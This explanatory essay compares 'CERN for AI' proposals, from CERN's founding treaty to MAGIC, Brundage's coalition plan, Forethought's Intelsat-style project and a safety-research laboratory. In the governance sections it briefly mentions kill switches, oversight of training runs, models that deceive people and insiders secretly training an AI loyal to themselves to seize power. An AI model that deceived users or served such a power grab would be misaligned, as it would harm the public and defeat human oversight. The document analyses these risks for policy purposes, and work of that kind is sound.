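# A CERN for AI: safety laboratory or general research cooperative, and what the public thinks

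## What a CERN for AI is, and the different things the name has meant

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed AI laboratory that many countries would fund and run together, sharing computing power and researchers. The name comes from CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states set up by treaty in the early 1950s. Scientists, campaigners and politicians have called for an AI counterpart since 2017, but they disagree about its purpose. Some want it to build the most capable AI in the world, under safer conditions than private companies offer. Others want it to study how to make AI safe and leave building AI systems to someone else. Still others mainly want it to give university scientists access to the equipment that much AI research now requires, because they cannot afford it themselves. These are disagreements about the laboratory's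 mandate, the purpose written into its founding rules, which determines what it may and must do.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to AI systems. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, and a large training run can take thousands of them in one data centre. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its output. Unlike chips, data sets, algorithms and weights can be copied for almost nothing by anyone who obtains them, so plans for a shared laboratory tend to start with a shared stock of chips.

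A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. It is a research problem because developers train models rather than program them line by line, so they cannot tell from the code what a model will do.

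### What CERN's treaty provides

Proposals for an AI laboratory usually borrow five things from CERN: a founding treaty, long-term government funding, one very expensive shared machine, open publication, and a ban on military work. All five have some basis in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971), though not always in the form people remember.

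The CERN Convention could take effect only once seven states, including Switzerland, had ratified it, and only if those states together provided at least 75 per cent of the contributions. Each member state has one vote in the governing Council, regardless of how much it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a new programme needs the approval of two-thirds of all the members, and a new member state must be approved unanimously. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

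CERN's members pay according to national income, on a scale that the Council resets every three years. The Council still approves budgets annually, so long-term funding depended on making it hard for members to leave. No state could give notice until the Convention had been in force for seven years, and a state that gives notice remains a member until the end of the following financial year. States that join later must also pay towards what the others have already built, which reduces the incentive to wait. That seven-year period covered the construction years, and since then CERN has depended on its members wanting to stay.

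Describing CERN as a single shared machine is a simplification. Article II allows it to run one or more laboratories, each with one or more particle accelerators, and the original programme at Geneva had two accelerators. Lew Kowarski, the physicist who directed the group that planned the site, explained why in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). The founders wanted an accelerator second to none, which would take years to build, and a smaller, more conventional one that would get Europeans experimenting together sooner. The treaty also covers theoretical work, training and advice to other institutes. An AI laboratory that started small, or did some of its work elsewhere, would still be recognisably modelled on CERN.

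Under Article II of its treaty, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. This duty covers only CERN's own results, and Article III lets any member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. Members give up little by accepting these rules, because the treaty confines CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". AI does not fit that description well. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people defending the software and the people attacking it. Such research is called dual-use because its results can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends. A laboratory that did much of it would struggle to promise both full publication and no military relevance.

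Some advocates of a joint AI laboratory want exclusivity, a rule that only the shared laboratory may build AI above a set level of capability or compute. They may have good reasons for it, but CERN is not a precedent. Nothing in CERN's Convention stops a member state from building its own accelerator, though CERN must try not to duplicate what its members' laboratories are already doing. CERN built its first large accelerator in what Kowarski called a "friendly race" with Brookhaven, an American laboratory that was building a similar machine.

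### How CERN came about

Kowarski described CERN as the result of physicists and politicians coming together with different aims. Physicists wanted accelerators that no single European country would pay for, especially after a new machine in California began to produce discoveries in 1947. Politicians wanted joint projects that would make European unity tangible. The two groups had got to know each other at the United Nations, whose atomic energy commission had brought in scientists as experts to work alongside diplomats.

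The idea first became public on 9 December 1949, at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie, who proposed an international laboratory with more resources than any national one. De Broglie did not mention nuclear physics. Governments were willing to spend money on atomic energy, but they were also secretive about it and inclined to work alone. The founders later chose high-energy particle physics because it was close enough to nuclear fission to benefit national programmes, but far enough from it to avoid the forbidden subject of uranium.

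At its June 1950 meeting in Florence, UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted a resolution by the American physicist Isidor Rabi in favour of regional research centres. Italy, France and Belgium then pledged about $10,000 for preliminary studies. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural science, recruited a board of consultants as individuals rather than as national delegates, and they had a plan ready when governments met in Paris in December 1951. UNESCO's Eastern European members were invited but did not respond. An agreement of 15 February 1952 created a provisional council, and it committed governments to so little money that enough of them ratified it within three months. Twelve states signed the full Convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. It entered into force on 29 September 1954, four months after builders started digging at the Geneva site.

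CERN took nearly five years to get from Lausanne to a legal institution, and it did not complete its large accelerator until November 1959. This was quick for an international organisation, but a new laboratory would need to move much faster to influence the next few years of AI. Kowarski attributed CERN's head start to its founders, who began work on a small scale before the legal process was finished and let scientists help design the organisation from the start. They also had a sharply defined goal. Kowarski thought that a huge machine attracts energetic people in a way that a worthy but vague aim, such as the future of physics, does not. A CERN for AI has never had an agreed equivalent of that machine.

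CERN's *Our History* gives two political motives for founding the laboratory: to stop the brain drain to America and to provide a force for unity in post-war Europe. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, by the historian John Krige (2004), shows that the proposal also served American aims. Rabi spoke in Florence with the State Department's authorisation. He named West Germany as a possible member at a time when the Allies still restricted German physics. A joint laboratory would let German physicists recover while confining them to non-military research. Rabi also opposed giving the laboratory a nuclear reactor, arguing that reactors would set its members competing for special relations with the United States. The plan matched the Marshall Plan's aim of strengthening Western Europe against communism. It would keep open, basic research going in Europe just as American physicists were returning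 to weapons work, and it would give American scientists a place to find out discreetly how good their Soviet colleagues were.

Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thought this gave Rabi too large a part. In *Cern’s Early History Revisited*, Schopper (2005) pointed out that European physicists and the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont had done much of the preparatory work before Florence. Krige (2005), in *CERN’s Early History Revisited*, replied that his purpose had been to place CERN within American plans for post-war Europe, not to hand out credit. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The physicists got their accelerators because several governments, including the United States, which never joined, had political uses for the laboratory. An AI laboratory would presumably need sponsors with similarly mixed motives.

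### From a talk in Geneva to the European Commission

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, suggested CERN as a model for AI on 7 June 2017, at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy credits him with being the first to suggest the idea in public. Marcus asked the audience to look down the street to CERN and said, "Maybe we need to have a model like that for global AI." The phrase "CERN for AI" does not appear in the rough transcript from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that organised the summit. Marcus argued that AI ought to be a public good and that neither company laboratories nor small academic ones would make it one. He made the case again that July in a newspaper article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward*.

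At the same summit, an official of the World Food Programme asked who would pay. *Panellists At UN* (Kenny, 2017) reports that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on equipment, and that Marcus agreed. Seven years later, Sastry and colleagues argued that compute for frontier models had become so expensive that countries could share the cost of a large cluster of chips, much as they had for CERN's accelerators and the International Space Station. So the early proposal mainly adopted CERN's way of working, with thousands of researchers from many disciplines on a common problem, while many later proposals have focused more on the equipment.

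For some time, few others joined Marcus's call for a CERN for AI. Stix (2021), a survey of the European Union's work on AI, attributed the call to "a single advocate" and listed its status as unclear. It also described the plan as pan-European, although Marcus had asked in Geneva for a global organisation. European researchers made two other proposals in open letters in 2018. One letter called for ELLIS, a cross-national laboratory focused on machine learning. The other called for CLAIRE, a confederation of existing AI laboratories, and drew more than 1,900 supporters. CLAIRE later adopted the "CERN for AI" label. The press list on its *CERN for AI* page, mostly from 2023, includes a letter to the Financial Times whose headline called talk of a CERN for AI "just rhetoric".

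By early 2024 Sastry and colleagues could cite seven earlier publications for the name, and it had come to cover things Marcus had not asked for in 2017. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, used it for a single facility that would centralise the training of frontier models. An international inspectorate would work alongside the facility. The usual model for such an inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practice could import chips in large numbers.

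Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, later called for a CERN for AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, welcomed her call as a way to transform Europe's technology sector and build AI that people can trust. Economic competitiveness had played little part in Marcus's talk, but it was now one of the reasons for having the laboratory. The GCSP lists the European Union's InvestAI programme and ICAIN, a network for computation and AI that Switzerland launched, among the projects that have relied on the analogy.

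### Sorting the proposals

Sastry and colleagues distinguish four versions of a CERN for AI by technical objective. The most general would provide computing resources for any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and for broadly shared benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. A "CERN for AI Safety" would work on one public good, the ability to understand and control how AI systems behave. The list does not specify whether the safety version would train large models of its own, and much of the later disagreement is about that question.

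Proposals also differ in form. The GCSP asks whether the result should be a centralised facility, a distributed network or a cooperative funding mechanism, and who should belong to it. These choices are largely independent of purpose. One supporter of a laboratory for AI safety may want a guarded campus and another a grant programme. The Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label, and it also concluded that people use the name for quite different things.

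In an October 2023 project for an AI governance course, Darryl Wright asked which of CERN's mechanisms an AI version would rely on. Wright used mechanism mapping, which involves writing down the steps by which an institution got its results in one setting and then checking whether each step would still work in another. Wright found some proposals vague and thought it unclear whether the goal was to make AI safer or more capable. Wright also warned that the comparison with CERN can create a false sense that we already know how to set up such an organisation.

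The warning seems right, and a rough version of the exercise shows why. No country would buy CERN's machine alone, so several bought it together. Its results had little direct military or commercial value, so they were content to publish them. Both reasons apply fairly well to a facility that serves university scientists, because universities cannot buy frontier-scale compute and much of what they would do with it is publishable. Both are doubtful for a laboratory that trains frontier models, since private companies already buy the machines and the product is valuable to businesses and armies as soon as it works. States would need another reason to join, such as fear of what companies or rival states might build without them.

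Such a laboratory would also have to decide how to give people access to its models. Sastry and colleagues describe several arrangements. The laboratory could keep the weights and let customers send requests to a model through a controlled interface. It could transfer the weights to licensed bodies in each member country, all of which would need extremely strong security. Or it could publish the weights if the risks looked low enough, perhaps because more capable models had overtaken the old one.

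To compare arguments, the proposals can be grouped by mandate into three types. The general research cooperative combines two of the versions that Sastry and colleagues separate, the all-purpose computing facility and the laboratory for public goods, because both are meant to serve scientists in many fields. The entries describe typical proposals, and individual ones differ.

| Mandate | What it would build | Who would get access | What it would publish |
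|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier laboratory | Frontier models of its own, with safety as its first aim | Its own staff; users in member countries through a controlled interface or licensed bodies | Safety findings; model weights only when the risk looks low |
| Safety research laboratory | Tests, tools and methods for making AI safe, using models that others have built | Its own staff and visiting safety researchers, on terms the developers accept | Most findings, except those that would help someone misuse a model |
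| General research cooperative | Shared computing power, data sets and research models | Scientists from member countries, in many fields | Results and data, and usually models, on CERN's pattern of open publication |

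## The case for a single secure laboratory to build advanced AI safely

The joint frontier laboratory is the most ambitious of the three mandates, because it would build the systems whose dangers worry its supporters. They argue that competition discourages safety work. Several companies in at least two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do. Safety work uses time, staff and chips that could have gone into a more capable model, so a company that devotes more to it risks losing the lead to one that devotes less. If the rivals pooled their work in a single project, it would have no close competitor and could stop for months to study a worrying result before continuing.

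None of this requires reckless developers. Each may sincerely want everyone to slow down, yet not want to be the only one that does. That seems to be the case now. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask for the companies to be merged.

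Merging projects is a further and more doubtful step. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle AGI, lists several ways competition helps safety. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, and may win customers by being safer, if customers can tell. Regulation could also restrain a race without ending it. Forethought concluded that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. The effect on the race with China could go either way, because pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause, or might prompt China to pool its own.

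The argument for merging is therefore strongest when the merger includes everyone, and an early detailed design made it compulsory.

### MAGIC: a monopoly by treaty

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. They thought that inspecting a model after a company had trained it, as many proposed AI rules would require, was too late because a system might become dangerous during training. Somebody has to watch the training run and be able to abort it, and that is much easier if all such runs happen in one place.

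To enforce the moratorium, member states would forbid training runs above a proposed limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Most AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers, which already record the size of the jobs they run, so governments could order the providers to refuse the largest ones. In the longer run, members would have to keep a directory of advanced chips. They would also stop exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to sign or broke the rules.

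The plan assumes that compute remains a good guide to what a model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability, and they proposed lowering the moratorium's compute limit as this happened. They did not intend the moratorium to affect ordinary AI development, such as software for medical imaging or fraud detection, but a limit that keeps falling would eventually apply to companies and universities that were originally below it.

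Inside the laboratory, researchers would begin with models no more capable than the largest of 2023. They would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known bounds, and would build something more capable only after proving the current system safe. Safer designs are likely to perform worse for the same money, a penalty that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". The best argument for exclusivity is that a monopoly could accept this penalty, while a company in a competitive market would lose to rivals with less safe products. But Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that they had little empirical evidence for the safer designs. If those designs failed, MAGIC would amount to a moratorium on advanced AI, which people who fear extinction might still accept.

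Security at MAGIC would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The hardware would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, work in separate compartments, and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. The site would be in a neutral country, and the authors suggested Singapore. Apart from the joint membership, this design has little in common with how CERN works.

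Keeping the world's most capable models in one place also creates a single point of failure. Forethought found the effect on theft hard to predict. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on a government's best protection, but it would also attract more determined attackers, perhaps before its defences were finished. A single laboratory is probably safer from theft than several companies with models of similar ability, because a thief would need to steal from only the worst-protected company. But if MAGIC's researchers wrongly concluded that a model was safe, no outside laboratory would have a comparable model to test and find the error.

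Hausenloy and colleagues also conceded that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central group. As a fallback, they suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would preserve some competition between approaches to safety but reduce security and control.

Any country could join. The United States and China might champion the project with an initial group of supporters, but they would have to promise early on that others could take part. Countries that would otherwise have no influence over AI would gain some, along with a share of the benefits. The first benefits were expected to be scientific discoveries made with narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Such discoveries cost almost nothing to share, so every member could have them.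 General-purpose systems would come later and bring in profits, which members would have to divide fairly by a method still to be worked out.

Open membership conflicts with tight security, since every new member brings more people who might leak something. The paper proposes that many countries observe the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then give up the right to build advanced AI in return for the products of a laboratory they could not inspect. Whether they would agree is a political question, and the paper expressly sets aside the political feasibility of a moratorium. It does cite a precedent, the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and industry moved to a substitute that did the same job. The AI equivalent would be a system that is safe by design, which MAGIC would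 still have to invent.

### The rules around the laboratory

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, placed MAGIC within a set of policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They proposed two limits on training compute. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher limit, which they also put at 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. Companies could train models between the two limits if they first gave regulators positive evidence that the models were safe, and the rules for smaller models would not change.

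The requirement for evidence responded to the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to adopt. Miotti and Wasil objected that under those policies a company continues development until tests reveal a danger, and may abandon its commitments if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as operators of nuclear plants do. A company might have to show, for instance, that it understood how its model reached conclusions and that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative. They acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to show such things. The middle tier would therefore probably have been closed to companies until researchers learned how.

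The package also included an emergency system, or "kill switch". Officials would monitor AI development for signs of danger and could order a company or data centre to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would hold regular drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. MAGIC would maintain this system, enforce the compute cap, and decide when to change the cap. It would be both a developer of advanced AI and the regulator that barred everyone else from developing it, unlike the IAEA, which does not run its own power stations.

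Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country to start by capping its own developers and building its own kill switch, then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after the first. States that stayed out would face chip export controls and sanctions, while those that joined would get technical help. The plan called for most of the major AI powers to sign within a year of the UK summit, by November 2024, but no such treaty exists. It required a government to restrain its own companies before knowing whether others would follow, which the AI race makes governments reluctant to do.

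### Brundage's plan: security first

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, looked for a way to begin without a worldwide ban. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, an essay written after the American election of 2024, described a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and grow into the world's leading AI developer. The short version of the plan has four steps:

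1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres together.
2. Speed up safety research together, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable.
3. Build AI far beyond human level while keeping it aligned with human values.
4. Distribute it around the world, mainly as distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

The "5-4-5 Plan" is an even shorter version. The coalition would first reach level 5 on the research organisation RAND's scale of security for model weights, then level 4 on a scale of AI safety, and then level 5 on a scale of capability. Each of these is the highest level on its scale.

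The order of the steps matters more than any single step, because if the members started by pooling their chips and trade secrets, they would quickly produce a more capable model that spies could steal, before agreeing on how to control it. Brundage wanted investment in security and safety to come first, though he expected the steps to overlap and did not propose freezing capabilities during the early ones.

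In the longer version, Brundage observed that the biggest AI data centres were insecure and the secure ones were small, so the coalition would have to build some that were both large and secure. Chips might carry location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers. An agency such as America's National Security Agency could regularly try to break in. The project might also divide up knowledge of its algorithms, so that a defector could take only part of it.

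During the safety step, companies would test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, which they did not generally allow at the time. They would use large numbers of AI systems for safety research and let outside scientists study the inner workings of the best models under guard. They would also ask governments and the public how much risk to accept, such as whether the next level of capability would justify a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

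The members would only then combine their resources to scale up one system or a few, with tests at agreed milestones. Brundage called this the most dangerous step if done carelessly. Afterwards, the coalition would offer different kinds of access, from limited use of its most capable model to published weights for weaker ones.

Brundage's proposal relies mainly on a lead over competitors, rather than on a legal monopoly like MAGIC's. A project that is far ahead can take its time over safety, because a small competitor cannot catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. It is much less certain how long such a lead would last against a large country outside the coalition.

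Brundage took the incentives to join more seriously than the MAGIC proposal did. AI companies might join to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence if the public saw them as reckless. A chipmaker such as Nvidia might make sales that export controls would otherwise block. Governments would face less danger from each other's military AI and could spend less on their own. Poorer countries would want access to the technology, and nearly everyone would want a say in the rules.

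Members could commit resources gradually. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then increase its contribution to 3 per cent. Members could also make pledges that became binding only when enough others had joined, as CERN's treaty did. Brundage wanted the United States to lead, with its closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply chipmaking technology joining early. The coalition would soon have to decide what role China should have.

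When someone at the Berkeley lecture asked why the idea was controversial, Brundage replied that it could go against some parties' interests. Brundage later decided that this answer was wrong, and in the essay blamed the lack of a detailed plan that addressed doubts about feasibility and showed companies and countries what they would gain. The first answer probably deserved more credit, because Brundage's plan leaves open how members would sell what they built and what would happen to military uses, the matters on which their interests conflict most. More detailed plans have appeared since, including one with a draft treaty, but no government has adopted them.

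### Who would control it

A laboratory with the world's most capable AI and no competitors would hold extraordinary power. Mainly for this reason, Forethought thought in 2024 that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, though it stressed that it was very unsure.

Forethought argues that competition between AI companies helps everyone else. Rival companies have the expertise to recognise each other's misconduct and a motive to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which spreads the benefits, whereas a monopolist can keep its best models for itself. A single project would probably work more closely with its government than several companies would, leaving fewer independent centres of power. In the worst case, the people in charge could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, which few outsiders would be able to detect, and use it to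 seize permanent control of a country.

Brundage replied by separating where the AI is located from who has the power to make decisions about it. Electricity companies are often monopolies that governments require to serve everyone. The laboratory's most serious decisions could need approval from a wide range of parties, and randomly selected people could make some of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and prepared responses to an attempted power grab inside the project.

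These are sensible precautions, but an electricity company operates under a much stronger state, which might not be true of a laboratory with superhuman AI. As Forethought pointed out, a company cannot abolish its competitors when they become inconvenient, but a monopoly may be able to abandon its own rules.

Forethought's 2024 analysis dealt mainly with a project close to the US government. International control would at least make it harder for one country to use the laboratory against the others. Largely for that reason, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project overseen by several democratic governments. The voting rules would matter a great deal because, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

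The 2026 proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on and named after the international satellite consortium founded in 1964. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on investment, with 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other eight founders together. Countries and companies could compete for much of the rest, but companies would have no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and its partners could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its eight partners.

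Two physical safeguards support the voting rules. The leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, if engineers can make that work, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to decrypt the full set. Unlike votes, these measures might still protect the smaller members if a larger one stopped respecting the treaty. But they would have to work even against the US government, which would have physical possession of the half of the data centres on American soil.

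Members would promise to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than the one proposed for MAGIC in 2023. Members seeking approval would have to let inspectors verify that the new model could not do much AI research by itself. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would receive a share of the profits, some access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members.

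The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. This would make AI advance faster. Under the proposal, that drawback is acceptable because the project would gain a big enough lead to stop at critical moments, even for a few months at a time. This reasoning holds only if the members actually stop. Forethought itself had warned in 2024 that a government that centralises AI development to beat China may find it politically harder to pause.

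### A joint laboratory that competes

Other supporters of a joint frontier laboratory do not want a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for such a laboratory on behalf of "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but too small to stay at the frontier alone. The team behind it included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By the paper's figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Everyone else can either depend on American or Chinese models, whose owners might copy their data or cut off their access, or use less AI and fall behind.

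The blueprint's economic argument is close to the original argument for CERN. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it, so countries save money by training one together. The blueprint projects that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. It calls these estimates rough and cites others that are far higher. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave.

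Responsible development is one of the partnership's aims, and the authors hope it will attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies. But they propose no limit on anyone else's work, and they expect the project to strengthen its members' military capabilities. If competition between developers is what makes AI dangerous, this laboratory adds another competitor. The authors suggest that other developers could instead become more responsible to compete for scarce talent. That might happen, but it requires developers to keep competing, which MAGIC was designed to prevent.

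### What Demis Hassabis has asked for

Demis Hassabis, the best-known supporter of a joint laboratory, is chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of the companies that such a laboratory would absorb or overtake. He raised the idea with the Guardian in October 2023, as Britain prepared for its AI summit. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that Hassabis wanted to begin with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the interview, part of which OODA Loop reproduced, he hoped to see "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety" after that, and perhaps one day an inspectorate like the IAEA. He was describing a laboratory for safety research and did not say that it should build AGI.

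Over the next two years Hassabis repeatedly said that international cooperation was necessary but hard to achieve. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports on his February interview at the Paris AI summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. He said that rules for AI work only if most countries accept them, and pointed to climate change as a discouraging example. In London that June, he argued that cooperation had to be international because so many countries were developing or hosting the technology, according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025).

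By January 2026 Hassabis was describing something closer to a joint frontier laboratory. At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if all the other major AI companies agreed to one. He replied, "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reprints the journalist Robert Wright's account. Hassabis said he had long dreamed that, as AGI approached, the best minds would come together in an international equivalent of CERN and take "the final steps" in a rigorous scientific way, with philosophers, economists and social scientists involved. But he added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

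Wright remarked that this was easy for Hassabis to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that AI leaders at Davos also generally thought it would probably be better to go slower. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that Google DeepMind was only one actor, alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories.

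In July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a proposal that needed much less agreement. It called for an American standards body, funded mostly by industry under federal supervision, that would test frontier models before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them. The essay does not mention a CERN for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year and had already briefed the Trump administration.

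Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a separate plan from the same month that would also slow AI development, but without merging the developers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others propose a verified agreement between the United States and China, under which several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence. They would be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. If the agreement held, it would provide the pause that is the main attraction of a single laboratory, and competitors could still watch each other. A single laboratory would still have fewer sites to inspect and could bring the best safety researchers together, but its supporters would have to show that these advantages were worth the extra concentration of power.

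## The case for a laboratory that does safety research and builds no frontier models

A safety research laboratory would avoid most of that concentration of power because it would study companies' models instead of owning the most capable AI. It would not need a monopoly like MAGIC's, so a few governments could set up the laboratory without first persuading every other developer to stop. It would also save the cost of training frontier models. But its researchers would depend on companies for access to the systems they study.

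### Why companies underfund safety research

The economic argument for public money is that safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and people can use it without paying. A published method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users is an example. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI safety may be underfunded by default for this reason. A shared project would let those who benefit split the cost.

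Suppose a safety method would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but no company would develop the method alone, because it would spend $10 million to get $4 million back. These invented figures leave out the benefit to the public, which would suffer much of the harm if a model helped someone build a weapon. A company could keep its method secret to stop rivals benefiting, but then each rival would have to pay to invent it again.

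Companies profit from some safety research, since customers want models that follow instructions. They are more likely to neglect work that mainly benefits outsiders or might embarrass the company. In a 2024 assessment of the CERN model, Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, said companies might undersupply resources such as benchmarks for comparing how robust models are, auditing tools, and data sets for detecting harmful biases.

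Governments, too, are tempted to let others pay, because a country can read published research without having funded it. Ho and colleagues suggested a partial solution borrowed from CERN. The laboratory would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states would collectively own its other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four international institutions that advanced AI might require. Three would build scientific consensus, set standards, and spread access to the technology. The fourth, the AI Safety Project, would do technical safety research on the scale of CERN or ITER, an international fusion experiment in France.

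The project would have a large supply of compute, engineers to run big experiments, and access to leading models under agreements with their developers. It would recruit leading experts in AI, AI safety and other relevant fields, including people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. These researchers would measure models' capabilities and reliability, look for training methods that reduce dangerous behaviour, and work out how to secure and monitor models in use and respond to accidents. The paper does not estimate how many staff or chips this would take.

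Ho and colleagues thought that the AI Safety Project, unlike CERN, need not be intergovernmental. Much of the expertise is in companies and non-profit organisations, and they wanted the project to use it. Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, they expected the most worried parties, such as the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups, to join first. Membership would need to broaden in the long run so that developers around the world would recognise the project's research and act on it.

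Ho and colleagues worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building frontier models. Researchers may understand a system better if they work beside the people who train it, and every company needs some staff who can recognise a danger. Ho and colleagues suggested giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles in the project. That would work well for developing new methods but less well for testing, because some researchers would be judging their own employer's products.

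The other worry was that developers might refuse access to their models. Someone who can study a model closely might copy its weights, train an imitation on its outputs, or learn enough about its design to build another. The developer would lose valuable secrets, and a dangerous technology might spread. Ho and colleagues proposed limiting the project's membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing research internally. But limiting membership conflicts with their hope that it would eventually be broad.

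Ho and colleagues also pointed out that not all research requires the same access. Researchers can develop tests, or try to provoke a model into misbehaving, through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to the model. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, needs the weights, but it may not need the latest and most sensitive model. Even with these remedies, they were unsure whether a separate project would be the best way to improve safety. Two of them, Brundage and Bengio, later contributed to plans for joint laboratories that would build their own frontier models and so would not need to ask other developers for access.

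### What international status would add

Chatham House thought that a CERN for AI might be uniquely placed to broker access to companies' models. Researchers could then test models from several developers and compare their safety, biases and robustness, which no single laboratory could do as well. They would need training data and design information along with the models. The laboratory could also bring in researchers from countries with little computing power.

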